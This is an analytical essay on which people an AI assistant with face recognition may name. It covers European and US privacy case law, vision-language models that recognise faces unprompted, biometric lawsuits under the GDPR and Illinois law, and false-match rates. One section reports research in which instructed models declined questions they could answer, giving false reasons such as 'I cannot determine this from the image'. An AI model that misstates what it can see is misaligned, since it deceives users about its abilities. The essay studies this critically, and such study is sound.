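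In *Axel Springer v. Germany*, the European Court of Human Rights listed six things to weigh when a publisher's freedom of expression conflicts with someone's private life. They are whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest; how well known the person is and what the report is about; the person's earlier conduct; how the publisher got the information and whether it is true; the content, form and consequences of the publication; and how severe the penalty is. The judges called the contribution to debate "an initial essential criterion". Even a well-known person can object to pictures that merely satisfy readers' curiosity. The court had earlier found no general interest in rumours about a president's marriage or in a famous singer's money troubles.

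The case shows how hard it is to measure fame, even with full evidence. A newspaper had reported that a television actor had been caught with cocaine at the Munich beer festival. One German court held that he was not at the centre of public attention. A higher court found him well known and very popular. The European judges noted that he had starred as a police superintendent in 54 episodes of a detective series and decided that he was a public figure. The newspaper's publisher won by twelve votes to five.

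In *Public interest journalism and privacy in the ECtHR case law*, Koltay (2026) argues that the court has stretched the ideas of "public figure" and "general interest" until they exclude very little. Judges now treat athletes and performers much like politicians, and a competent journalist can link almost any picture to a matter of general interest. Meanwhile, political advisers and reclusive business people may have real influence without being known to the public. Koltay suggests that judges might do better to drop the category of public figure and consider only whether the information concerns public affairs.

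That principle is attractive for a court but would be difficult for an assistant to apply, because a user who asks "Who is this?" supplies a picture but no article. The assistant could ask why the user wants to know, but it couldn't check the answer. The readers of these tabloids also already knew who the princess was. The dispute was over what a magazine could show of her life, whereas an assistant has to decide whether to identify someone the user doesn't recognize.

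### Public status fades

In 1998, a Spanish newspaper announced an auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. He had no public role, and years later a Google search for his name still led to the announcements. In *Google Spain SL and Google Inc v Gonzales* (2014), the European Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove such links even when the page is lawful and accurate, because information can lose its relevance with time. The court made an exception where the person's role in public life gives the public a stronger interest in finding the information.

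European data protection regulators then drew up 13 criteria for these requests, including whether the person is a minor. They treated a "role in public life" as broader than being a public figure, according to *Interpreting right to be forgotten*, a commentary by the law firm Fieldfisher. It can cover business people and members of regulated professions. This makes sense for a search engine, since patients may want to know about a dentist's malpractice, but it would be a poor rule for photographs, because there is no need to identify the dentist from a beach photo.

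The passage of time also helped a driver who had caused a fatal accident in Belgium in 1994. He had served his sentence, but the online archive of the newspaper Le Soir still gave his full name. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Belgium* (2023) reports that an order to anonymise the article did not violate the publisher's freedom of expression. The judges considered how long ago the accident had happened and whether the driver was well known.

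For powerful people, time can have the opposite effect. After President Mitterrand of France died, his heirs got the courts to ban his doctor's book about his illness. Koltay recounts that the European judges found an indefinite ban disproportionate, partly because the public's interest in the history of his presidency grew with time after his death. Koltay objects that only nine and a half months had passed.

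A fair expiry rule would therefore depend on why a person was public. A former minister's decisions remain part of the historical record, while a man who was in the news for one accident should be able to return to private life. A vision-language model doesn't make this distinction, and if it learned both faces, it may be able to name both people for as long as it is in use. Removing a search link doesn't change the model, which could still supply the name someone needs to search for a person's past.

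### The people in between

Small online creators choose to have an audience, but often a narrow one. Suppose a man makes a living by turning wooden bowls on camera for 40,000 subscribers. Under *Gertz*, he is probably private unless he joins a controversy, such as by campaigning against a ban on tropical timber. European judges would give his privacy less weight to some extent because he sought publicity, as they did with the actor, who had talked about his private life in interviews. Koltay cites the legal scholar Gavin Phillipson's objection that people who share some things voluntarily keep the right to control the rest. This objection is especially strong for creators who use a pseudonym. An assistant could name the bowl-turner's channel, which he wants people to know, but withhold his legal name, which he may have good reason to keep from his audience.

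People who go viral against their will may be better known than most politicians for a week. In *Peck v. the United Kingdom* (2003), a local council had released security footage of a recognisable man in a street during a mental health crisis, to show that its new cameras were useful. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his privacy, since being in a public place had not made him a public figure. American courts start from a similar presumption, because the Supreme Court expected in *Gertz* that involuntary public figures would be rare. The number of people who have seen a face is a particularly bad test in these cases, because the people seen most widely may not have consented to any of the exposure.

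The law usually treats relatives of famous people as private individuals, though their own conduct can change that. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* that a woman was not a public figure merely because the press had covered her divorce from a wealthy man. European judges ruled in favor of a Latvian lawyer whose partner chaired a political party, after a magazine published secretly taken photos of her leaving a maternity ward with her baby. But they ruled against the girlfriend of a senior Finnish official because she had taken part in a public altercation outside his family home.

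Children do not choose to be public figures. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless sided with a magazine that revealed that Prince Albert of Monaco had a son, because the birth might have affected the dynasty. Koltay accepts that the public had an interest in the birth but sees no justification for printing the child's picture. An assistant could apply the same distinction by saying that a prince has a son but not naming a boy in a photograph.

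Unlike viral celebrities, local officials hold power but are known to few people. Sullivan counted as a public official though he was only a city commissioner, but Gertz's brief service on housing committees appointed by Chicago's mayor did not make him one. A councillor who votes on planning applications does count, even if at most a thousand people would recognise her. Residents have good reason to know who she is when she is at a council meeting, but hardly any when she is at the swimming pool.

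Police officers also exercise public power, but usually without seeking attention. German courts ordered the news site Bild to take down footage of an arrest at a Bremen nightclub unless it blurred one officer's face. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated freedom of expression, because the German courts' reasoning could have led to a ban on publishing any unedited pictures of officers at work without their consent. The ruling protects showing an officer's face, but that is different from naming him. Viewers can judge an arrest without knowing who made it, and an investigator who needs a name can ask the police force.

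The public may have a strong interest in a crime but a much weaker one in seeing the suspect's face. A Dutch newspaper printed a portrait of a rapper suspected of stabbing three people, one of whom died, without giving his full name. Dutch courts held that the portrait was unnecessary, and European judges let the decision stand. In *Wolston v. Reader's Digest* (1979), the US Supreme Court likewise rejected the idea that anyone who commits a crime automatically becomes a public figure. An assistant also has reason to be cautious because a suspect may be innocent, and a name attached to an arrest photo is likely to stay attached after an acquittal.

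Victims have an even stronger claim to privacy. When a French magazine printed a photograph of a murdered prefect lying in the street, the European court accepted an order requiring the magazine to state that his family had not consented. The court based its decision on his relatives' distress so soon after his death, even though he had been a senior official.

The dead are usually the easiest group to justify naming, because American law generally allows no libel claim on behalf of a dead person and the EU's data protection regulation covers only the living. The case is strong for a statesman who died a century ago, but weaker for someone who died last week and whose family is still grieving. A provider could set a waiting period after death, but the assistant would need the person's identity and date of death to apply it.

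### Six people and five tests

The table applies five tests to six invented people from these groups. The search test treats people as public if their name returns more than 10,000 results, which is an arbitrary cut-off. The test of whether someone earns a living from screen appearances is based on the idea behind Google's celebrity definition, but includes online video. The two legal columns are estimates of how courts would probably decide.

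| Person | Own Wikipedia page | More than 10,000 search results | Lives by voluntary screen appearances | US defamation law | European balancing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl-turner with 40,000 subscribers | No | No (6,000) | Yes | Private, unless he joins a controversy | Less protection for his videos than for his home life |
| Commuter whose fall on ice was seen 30 million times | No, only a page about the clip | Yes (400,000) | No | Private | Private |
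| Film star's daughter, aged seven | No | Yes (90,000) | No | Private | Private, with rare exceptions |
| Town councillor | No | No (1,200) | No | Public official | Public in her official role |
| Police officer filmed making an arrest | No | No (300) | No | Public official in most courts | Publishers may usually show his face on duty |
| Little-known rapper accused of a stabbing | Yes | Yes (50,000) | No, he works in a warehouse | Probably private on the accusation | Courts may restrict his portrait |

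Only the rapper counts as a public figure under the Wikipedia test, though a European court might stop newspapers from printing the rapper's portrait. The commuter and the child also count under the search-count test, though neither chose to be known. Only the bowl-turner counts under the screen test. All three tests leave out the councillor and the police officer, the two people whom American law would treat as public in their work. European law would also come closer to treating these two as public than any of the others.

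These six are hard cases, so the table exaggerates how often the tests disagree. Every test would classify the library's bystander as private, and all except the screen test would clearly classify the senator as public. Still, the measures that software can easily collect track attention, whereas legal status depends more on power and choice. Moving the search cut-off wouldn't fix this. At 1,000 results, the councillor would count as public, but so would the bowl-turner, and the commuter and the child would still be misclassified.

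A vision-language model is probably also better at recognising people who have received more public attention, so it is more likely to name the commuter than the councillor, although the case for naming the councillor is much stronger.

### Who should decide

Letting the training data determine who counts as a public figure is the hardest option to defend. A vision-language model has no list of names like the one Harvey could inspect and criticise in MS-Celeb-1M, and nobody at the company that built the model can explain why it recognises one academic and not another.

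Courts have the authority and the evidence to decide well, but they are slow. The first article about the actor's arrest appeared in September 2004, and the European judgment came in February 2012. Judges could still review a provider's definition of a public figure, though not each picture. They would not all apply the definition the same way, because the European judges mainly let national courts assess how well known somebody is, especially somebody known mainly in one country. An American company's staff might never have heard of the German detective series that made the actor famous.

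People know best how publicity harms them. BSR pointed out that celebrities can face far more harassment than most private people, particularly when fame combines with characteristics such as race, religion or sexuality. That is a strong argument for letting actors and online creators opt out, but not for giving office-holders a veto over pictures of their public work.

The provider has to make the initial decision about who counts as a public figure, since only it can act before the assistant answers. It has an interest in the outcome, because a product that names more people is more useful to many customers. BSR suggested that companies work towards common standards, including a definition of celebrity and opt-out procedures. A shared definition would prevent a person from being treated as public in one app and private in another, but a mistake in it would affect every app that used it.

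The procedure in *Google Spain* is a workable way to limit the provider's power. A person who wants a link removed asks Google first, and can take a refusal to a regulator or a court. An assistant's provider could follow the same procedure if it published its definition of a public figure and let people object. The definition should start from public office and from work that people have chosen to do in front of an audience. Search counts and page views could help staff find people to review, but they alone shouldn't make anyone a public figure.

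## Whether exempting the famous means recognising every face

A published definition tells a provider whom its assistant may name, but the assistant still has to find out who is in the picture. Critics of the fame exemption see a contradiction here, because a system can't tell that the library's bystander is a private person until it has examined his face. Their argument has three premises:

1. To name only public figures, a system must find out whether each face in a picture belongs to one.
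2. It can do so only by analysing every face in a way that could identify the person.
3. Analysing a private person's face in that way wrongs him, even if no name comes out.

The exemption for public figures intrudes on the private people it should protect if three premises are true: the system must analyse a face to tell whether the person is famous, that analysis could identify a bystander, and it wrongs him. The first is hard to deny for most pictures, although a badge or caption sometimes shows who somebody is. The other two depend on how the system works.

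### A gallery that discards the bystander

The software compares each of the four faces in the library photograph with a gallery of a hundred senators, making 400 comparisons. It creates the same kind of template for the bystander as for the senator, so the second premise is true. But the comparisons show only that the bystander doesn't closely resemble any of the hundred senators. The software never had his name, and it can delete his template at once.

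Facebook's Tag Suggestions, which proposed names for the people in a user's photos, treated people without accounts in much this way. According to *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, the software turned each face into a template called a face signature and compared it with the stored templates of the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition. It deleted the new signature whether or not it found a match, so each one existed for a fraction of a second.

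A hotel doorman watching for a film star also looks at every guest, and few guests would object. Face-matching software differs from the doorman because it can be given ten thousand new faces overnight. Anyone who controls the gallery can add one picture of the bystander, and the same software will then find him in every later photograph. The third premise is more convincing as an objection to how easily people can be added than as an objection to the discarded template. A provider can answer much of this objection by publishing the list of people in the gallery and letting nobody else add to it. It can also run the matching tool only when a user asks who someone is, so that a question about the colour of the library's banner produces no templates.

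### A model that recognises people unprompted

A vision-language model can recognise a person even when the user asks about something else. In *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026), Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues asked six models to estimate the age of the person in a photograph and reply with a single number. Shown the actor Will Smith at 32, Google's Gemma 3 answered 50, close to his age when the model's training data ended. The model had apparently recognised him and recalled his age instead of judging it from the picture.

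To measure this "identity shortcut", the researchers compared the models' guesses with those of MiVOLO, a dedicated age estimator that had probably seen few celebrities in training. Because any two estimators will disagree somewhat about any face, the researchers subtracted the average disagreement on other people from the average disagreement on celebrities a model could name. The difference was 1.45 years for Gemini 3 Flash, 1.16 for Gemma 3 and between 0.25 and 0.41 for three other models. It was about zero for Qwen 3.5, which the researchers attribute to that model taking the shortcut on every celebrity picture, even when it misidentified the person.

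Images of strangers sometimes trigger the shortcut too. The researchers collected 200 images from a video platform after the models' training data ended, and checked whether the models' internal states resembled those for known or unknown people. The pattern for known people appeared in 18 per cent of the images with Qwen 3.5 and 11 per cent with Gemma 4, but in under 1 per cent with Gemma 3. Telling the models to ignore who the person was made no noticeable difference to their answers. A system prompt may therefore keep a name out of the reply without stopping the model from recognising the person.

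*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* examined how far into a model recognition happens. The researchers ran LLaVA 1.5 7B on pictures of two subjects and, at a chosen layer, replaced its internal data for the first picture with its data for the second. Swaps in the first half of the network usually made the model name the second subject. From about layer 20 of 32, the swap no longer changed the answer, because the identity had already passed from the image data to the part of the model's processing that produces the reply. This experiment asked the model for a name, so only the age experiment shows recognition that nobody requested.

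The model can't find a name for the bystander, but it still encodes his face. Shahgir and colleagues marked a face in one picture and had models find the same person among four faces in another. With computer-generated faces, which no model could have learned beforehand, Qwen3-VL 8B chose correctly 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Comparing the model's internal representations directly, instead of using its answers, gave the right match 74 per cent of the time. For celebrities, the figures were 84 and 93 per cent respectively. A vision-language model thus produces something like a crude face template for everyone in the picture, whatever its rule on names.

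### What a refusal leaves in place

The available evidence suggests that a blanket refusal mostly stops a model from saying that it recognises someone, not from recognising them, so it would probably not escape the objection. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three open-weight models ordinary questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain when the answer was uncertain or not visible. With the instruction, the models declined questions that they otherwise answered.

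The researchers then measured how much the image still influenced each layer:

V = z(original image) − z(corrupted image)

Here z is the score the model gives to the first word of its reply. V would fall to about zero if the model had stopped using the picture, but it stayed well above zero for declined questions. This shows only that the refusal depended on the picture, because the first word of a declined reply is part of the refusal. The model could still have lost the answer itself.

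A second experiment is more persuasive. Gupta and Chakraborty computed the average difference between the models' internal states when they declined and when they answered, then suppressed that difference as the models ran. The models went back to giving answers based on the picture, with no retraining, so the information must have been present when they declined. But the questions were not about faces, and the refusals came from an instruction, whereas GPT-4V's came from training. A direct test would look for names in the internal states of a model trained to withhold them.

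If trained refusals work the same way, the objection applies to a blanket refusal almost as much as to a fame exemption. A model that names no one and a model that names only the famous would both recognise the senator and encode the bystander's face. They would differ only in whether they tell the user the senator's name. A model that never learned to match faces to names, combined with a gallery tool that runs on request, would analyse fewer faces than either.

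It is possible to build a model that can name few people. *MERLOT Reserve* (2022) describes a model of video, sound and text whose developers did not aim to make it recognise people. It named celebrities correctly less than 11 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for CLIP. The developers concluded that a model can learn to reason well about events without memorising individuals, though they wanted more research. The model is now old, and a provider would have to find out how much other ability a current model loses when it learns no names.

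Imgrund and colleagues tried to suppress recognition in finished models. They averaged the internal states for known people and for unknown people, then shifted the state for each new picture towards the unknown average:

new state = state + 3 × (unknown average − known average)

The models' age estimates improved in eight of ten tests, and the average error fell by about 11 per cent overall. That is good evidence that the shift weakened the shortcut. The researchers did not report whether a shifted model could still name the person if asked, which a provider would need to know.

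### What the wording of a refusal reveals

Suppose an assistant with a fame exemption gives two different refusals. It replies "I don't name private people" when it recognises someone who isn't public, and "I don't recognise this person" when it has no name for the face. A man uploads a photograph of a woman he saw on a train. If the model can recognise 20 in every 1,000 private people, there is a 2 per cent chance that it can recognise her. The first reply raises that to near certainty. He can also infer that the model probably recognises her because several captioned pictures of her are on the web, so a face search engine would be worth paying for.

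Recognition can also reveal whose pictures were in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues designed their experiments to test whether a model's developers had used pictures of a particular person. For the models trained on 400 million pairs, the test gave no false positives, although only eight of the people tested were absent from the data. If a model had learned from photographs of patients with a certain disease, recognising a face would reveal that person's diagnosis. The researchers add that a person could use such a test to show that a company had trained on her photographs and demand that it delete them.

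As with a blanket refusal, the remedy is to give the same truthful reply in both situations, such as "I can't give a name for this person. I name only public figures I recognise." But honest users also learn less from this reply. Someone with a blurred picture of a senator can't tell whether a sharper one would help, and a woman who wants to know if the model has learned her face can't find out.

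If a provider simplified the reply by having the assistant always say that it doesn't recognise anyone, the assistant would be lying whenever it did recognise someone. The models in Gupta and Chakraborty's experiment came close to this when they were instructed to be cautious and declined with phrases such as "I cannot determine this from the image", since they had answered the same questions about the same images without that instruction. An assistant can give a false reason even though nobody at the company chose to deceive users.

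Refusals are harder to word for former public figures. If the assistant stops naming a man twenty years after he was in the news, saying it "no longer" names him reveals that he was once well known. He needs the same refusal as someone who was never famous.

Consistent wording doesn't prevent every leak, because users can ask other questions. In the experiments with LLaVA and similar models, a common mistake on questions about the subject's spouse, parent or child was to answer with the subject's own name. Age estimates may leak information too. Imgrund and colleagues found that adding noise or blur to pictures changed most models' age estimates less for celebrities than for other people. A user could upload several degraded copies of a photograph and take a steady estimate as a hint that the model recognises the face. The researchers measured averages over many pictures, so a single photograph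 would give only a weak hint. Users could get the same hint under a blanket refusal, unless the assistant also declined to estimate ages.

### European law looks at the purpose

Article 4(14) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. A face template fits this definition, but a photograph alone does not. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

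A provider might argue that it processes the bystander's template only to rule him out. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, discusses a very similar case in its guidelines on video devices, in which a hotel's cameras alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have all agreed to be in the gallery, but the board considers the system unlawful unless every other guest it scans has consented too. The recognition objection raises the same problem about library visitors. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the regulators who wrote them also enforce the law.

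In *Bridges*, a 2019 case about police cameras in Cardiff, the High Court of England and Wales also held that the police had carried out sensitive processing of people's biometric data even when the software deleted it almost instantly. The deleted data belonged to people who matched nobody, and no officer ever saw it. An appeal court later ruled against the police on other grounds. The case concerned a data law specific to policing, and a street camera differs from a picture that a user uploads, but the reasoning about deletion would apply to both.

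Article 9 has another exception, for data that the person has "manifestly made public". It can't cover the bystander, whose face the system also has to process. It may not even cover a senator who prints her face on posters. In its guidelines on police face recognition, the board takes the view that publishing a photograph does not make public the biometric data that software can extract from it.

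Because Article 9 of the GDPR depends on purpose, a blanket refusal to name people may have a legal advantage over an exemption for public figures, even if it has no technical one. Suppose a user uploads a photo of four people at a library, one of them a senator. If the user asks what they are wearing, nobody is trying to identify them, even if the model recognises the senator. But once the provider offers to name senators, identification becomes one of its purposes, and when the user asks "Who are these people?", the model processes all four faces for that purpose. It is still unclear how European courts would treat a vision-language model on this point.

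The EU's AI Act fits systems that search a face database better than models that name people from memory. It defines biometric identification as establishing who someone is by comparing their biometric data with data stored in a database. A model working from memory has no database entries to compare, so it may fall outside the definition, even though a bystander would notice no difference. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras. The European Commission's guidelines exempt collections used to train or test models if those collections don't identify the people in them. Captioned web pictures identify many people, so a provider's legal position could depend on whether a regulator treats the trained model as a kind of database.

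### Illinois law looks at what the data can do

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, requires a private company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects or captures a "scan of hand or face geometry". The law excludes photographs. People can sue without showing harm, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless, according to the National Law Review's *2025 Year-In-Review* (2025). Plaintiffs filed at least 100 proposed class actions under the law in 2025.

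Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded pictures of him. A lower court thought it unreasonable to make Facebook seek consent from strangers. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because the law protects "a person's or a customer's" data and so covers people who, like the library's bystander, have no connection to the company.

Zellmer lost anyway. The judges held that a biometric identifier must be capable of identifying someone, and he had not rebutted Meta's evidence that face signatures could not. At most they indicated age and sex, and not always correctly, since the software had once matched him to a woman. But Facebook used the same kind of signature to suggest his friends' names, and it had no template of Zellmer to compare his with. The ruling is therefore more reassuring for a system that compares faces with a short, closed gallery than for one where somebody might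 add the bystander to the gallery.

The court also left open whether making a signature and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting or capturing it. Williams notes in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Could Lower BIPA Risk but Threat Remains* that the decision doesn't bind Illinois courts, though it may help businesses that discard scans that don't match.

Other judges have applied a similar test, with mixed results. In 2024 one dismissed a suit over software that X used to scan images for nudity, because the plaintiff had not alleged that the software's digital fingerprints of images identified anyone, as Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X* explains. In April 2026 a photo-sharing service for university events won dismissal because the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that it collected biometric data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University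 Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026). Wood (2026) reports in *MAC Must Face Customer's Makeup Try-On BIPA Suit* that a suit over virtual make-up went ahead two months later because the customer had plausibly alleged that the face scans could identify people.

The most important pending case concerns Apple's Photos app, which groups pictures of the same person on the user's own device. In June 2026 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel let the case proceed as a class action. She noted in her ruling that the app's "faceprints" carry no names but that Apple knows who owns each device (quoted in Legal Newsline, *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans*). Apple then argued that Samsung's recent victory in a federal appeals court should decide the case in Apple's favour (Bott, 2026, *Apple Seeks Win In Biometric Privacy Case, Citing 7th Circ*). On 30 September the judge denied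 most of both sides' requests for a ruling without trial (Provance and Parrish, 2026, *5 BIPA Lessons For Businesses From Apple Faceprint Ruling*).

An Illinois jury is due to decide in April 2027 whether faceprints are scans of face geometry and whether they can identify anyone. *Padia për “gjurmët e fytyrës”*, an Albanian article based on Reuters reporting, says the plaintiffs' lawyers put the class at about eight million people, which would make the theoretical maximum damages $40 billion. If the plaintiffs win, the jury will have found that using software to sort faces can be illegal even if the software doesn't name anyone.

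### The first suits over chatbots

Plaintiffs have begun to make the same claim about AI assistants. Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station, reported one such lawsuit in March 2026. The plaintiff had uploaded a close-up of himself to Gemini and asked for a professional portrait in a suit. He alleges that Google scanned his face without written consent. Similar lawsuits against xAI, which makes Grok, followed in October.

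One of these, by Scott Wilson, addresses the exclusion for photographs directly. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Not Just A Selfie* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that Wilson objects to the representation of the face that Grok allegedly derives from the picture. He cites answers in which Grok rates users' faces by features such as the angle of the jaw, and argues that Grok must have measured the jaw to report its angle. That inference is doubtful, because a language model can produce a plausible figure without measuring anything. His better argument is that Grok can change a person's age or facial hair and keep them recognisable, so it must retain a good deal about the particular face.

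No court appears to have decided whether a multimodal model's internal representation of a face is a scan of face geometry. In October, the National Law Review's *When AI-Generated Images Trigger Biometric Privacy Risks* described the Grok suits as at an early stage, with nothing proved.

If Wilson's theory succeeds, refusing to name people will be a weak defence, because the claim concerns what the model derives from a face, not what it tells the user. Claude and Gemini would face the same question. Wilson could have signed a release for his own selfie, but the bystander at the library has no dealings with the company. The law would protect the bystander, under the reasoning in *Zellmer*, if what the model derives from his face could identify him. His lawyers could cite results like those of Shahgir and colleagues, in which a model's internal data were often sufficient to pick out the same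 unknown face in a second picture.

### Matching on the phone, deleting, blurring and asking first

A provider could put the gallery on the user's phone. If a template consists of 512 numbers of four bytes each, templates for 5,000 public figures take up about 10 megabytes. The phone would compare the faces and send only the names that matched, so the provider would never receive the bystander's template. But most assistants run on the provider's servers, so the photograph itself goes there, and a vision-language model would encode the bystander's face anyway. Local processing also leaves the provider's liability uncertain. *Apple Faces Trimmed Down BIPA Trial Over Faceprint Claims* (Bott, 2026) reports that Apple argued unsuccessfully that encryption shielded it from liability. The judge reasoned that Apple controls the software and the servers and could remove the encryption.

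Deleting face templates immediately limits what a thief, an employee or the police can find later. It works best in a dedicated system that keeps no pictures. In an assistant, the model's internal data soon disappear, but the photograph often stays in the conversation history, and anyone who has it can compute the template again. Wilson alleges that xAI kept facial data in stored conversations and probably in training data. A promise to delete templates therefore gives little protection unless it covers the pictures too.

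Blurring every face before the model sees it, as Bing did, answers the objection most completely, but it ends the exemption because it hides the senator too. A provider could instead compare each face with a gallery of public figures first, then blur only the faces that have no match. The vision-language model would see the senator and no strangers, so it could not recognise a private person from memory. However, the system would still create a short-lived face template for each stranger, and the assistant could no longer describe a stranger's expression.

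Even blurring faces can lead to a lawsuit. Plaintiffs accused YouTube of harvesting biometric identifiers without consent through its Face Blur tool, and a judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Biometric Update's *Insurance liability under Illinois biometric data privacy law gets another look*. Google met a related problem when its photo editor began refusing to alter faces. The software has to detect a face before it can decline to edit it, and Biometric Update's *Google explains its restriction on biometric ID editing* suggested that this detection might require consent in some states. *Zellmer* eases the concern somewhat, since the judges there held that locating a face in a picture doesn't identify anyone.

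The assistant can also ask the user for a name first, as Claude's face-blind prompt allowed, and take his word for it. If he names a senator and wants confirmation, the matching tool can compare the faces with her template alone, which takes four comparisons for the library photograph instead of 400. The tool should confirm only people in the gallery and give one fixed reply to every other name. Otherwise, the man from the train could try names until the tool confirmed one. The tool compares a bystander's face with one template at most. This method doesn't help a user who doesn't know who the woman at the lectern is.

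## Lookalikes, wrong names and unequal accuracy

A fame exemption, which lets a matching tool name public figures, keeps private people unnamed only when the tool correctly classifies them as not famous. If it mistakes a bystander for a film star, it gives him the star's name, which can harm him even if the tool deletes his face template within a second.

### How often a stranger matches somebody famous

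The risks already given for curated lists of different lengths come from a general formula. With N people in the gallery and a false match rate f, the chance that an unlisted face matches at least one entry is

1 − (1 − f)^N

Here 1 − f is the chance that the software correctly tells the stranger from one celebrity, which it must do N times. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. When N × f is well below one, the answer is close to N × f, so doubling the list roughly doubles the errors.

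If the gallery holds 10,000 celebrities and f is one in a million, the formula gives 0.00995, so the software misnames about 1 per cent of private faces. Suppose it processes a million faces, of which 10,000 belong to listed celebrities. If it finds 95 per cent of those, it gives 9,500 right names. It also gives a celebrity's name to about 9,850 of the 990,000 private faces, so it produces more wrong names than right ones.

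Raising the threshold reduces both figures, but by different proportions. In the second and third rows below, the share of celebrities found is an assumption, because it depends on the software and the photographs.

| False match rate | Celebrities found | Right names | Private faces misnamed | Wrong share of all names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 95% | 9,500 | 9,850 | 51% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 9,000 | 990 | 10% |
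| 1 in 100 million | 80% | 8,000 | 99 | 1% |

On these assumptions, the strictest setting misses 1,500 correct names but avoids putting wrong names to about 9,750 private individuals' faces. A provider should probably accept that trade-off, because a celebrity the software misses is treated the same way everyone would be if it refused to name anyone.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), slides from the US agency that tests face recognition software, gives a smaller example. A casino compares 10,000 visitors a day against a gallery of 500 known cheats. At one false match per million comparisons, it can expect five false alarms daily. Staff check each flagged visitor's companions, car and further photographs before they act, whereas an AI assistant's user gets the name without these checks.

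NIST also compares aircraft boarding, where nearly everyone who faces the camera is in the database, with a watchlist at a football stadium, where almost nobody is. False matches at the gate do much of their harm to the airline, but at the stadium they harm bystanders. An assistant that names only famous people is in much the same position as the stadium. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid was too, and its system for spotting suspected troublemakers produced thousands of false matches. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

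High accuracy figures often concern people who are in the database being searched. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes enrolling a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other people. Algorithms from 2026 ranked him first even when the search photo showed him in full profile. Grother, who works on NIST's tests, concludes that a face search will always succeed under certain conditions, one of which is that the person is in the database. A private individual isn't in a database of celebrities, so this success rate doesn't show how likely he is to be misidentified.

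### Resemblance, twins and tiny faces

The 1 per cent in the worked example is an average, and the risk varies from person to person. Suppose users upload 100 pictures of each of many private people. A man who closely resembles a listed actor may get the actor's name in dozens of his pictures, while most people never get a wrong name. If every picture instead carried an independent 1 per cent risk, the software would misname 63 per cent of those people at least once, but hardly anyone more than a few times.

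A provider could prevent the error by storing the man's face template with a note that he isn't the actor. But the provider would then hold biometric data on a private person, which a gallery of public figures is meant to avoid.

Identical twins are the extreme case of lookalikes. NIST warns that a search can match a person's photo to their twin's gallery entry even at a high threshold. According to Grother, about 0.7 per cent of people in the United States are identical twins. If celebrities are typical, around 70 people on a list of 10,000 have an identical twin, who may be a private individual.

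The size and angle of a face also affect the risk of a false match. Grother shows that a face of only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against somebody else's. False matches also become more common as the head turns away from the camera. The library's bystander, small and half turned at the edge of the frame, is therefore more likely to be falsely matched than the senator at the lectern. A provider can easily reduce this risk by refusing to match faces below a minimum size.

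The formula can also overstate the danger of a long list. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) cautions that it doesn't apply to an important group of search algorithms, which do not carry out N separate comparisons. Some developers adjust each score based on the whole gallery, and others arrange the templates in a searchable graph. With some of these systems, false matches stay roughly constant as the gallery grows, so a provider has to test the system it intends to use. Deleting a person from the faster search structures is not always simple, which may be a drawback for a service that promises an opt-out.

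### Members of Congress and 25,000 arrest photos

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition to build a gallery from 25,000 public arrest photos, then searched it for every member of the House and Senate at the default settings. The test cost $12.33. The software falsely matched 28 members to people who had been arrested (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

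The software falsely matched about 5 per cent of the 535 members of Congress. Putting that figure and the gallery size into the formula gives a false match rate of about two in a million per comparison. Rekognition could therefore be very good at telling any two people apart and still link a senator to a stranger's arrest.

Amazon objected to the settings. A spokesperson told Route Fifty (*Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems*, 2018) that the 80 per cent confidence threshold was acceptable for "hot dogs, chairs, animals, or other social media use cases" but not for identifying individuals with reasonable certainty. The spokesperson said police should use at least 95 per cent. Matt Wood, who helped lead machine learning at Amazon Web Services, then recommended 99 per cent for police work. According to GeekWire, he also said Amazon had repeated the search at that threshold against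 850,000 faces and found no false matches.

The rerun is good evidence that a stricter threshold reduces false matches. It produced none in roughly 450 million comparisons, which suggests a false match rate below about one in 150 million, at least 300 times lower than in the ACLU's search. However, the members of Congress were not supposed to be in the gallery, so the rerun couldn't show how many genuine matches the stricter setting would miss.

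The ACLU replied that Amazon had moved from 80 to 95 to 99 per cent within 48 hours, and that 80 was Amazon's own default. The criticism is fair because many customers never change a default. Amazon's advice on identifying celebrities was also inconsistent. Wood said 80 per cent was good enough for "celebrities on social media", but celebrities are individuals too, and many people in social media pictures aren't celebrities.

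About 11 of the 28 false matches, nearly 40 per cent, were of people of colour, who made up 20 per cent of Congress. If race had made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur only about 1.5 per cent of the time. This may be because the software was worse at telling Black and Latino faces apart, or because the arrest photos included a large share of Black and Latino people, which would give members from those groups more chances of a false match. Snow does not break the arrest photos down by race.

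### What NIST has measured

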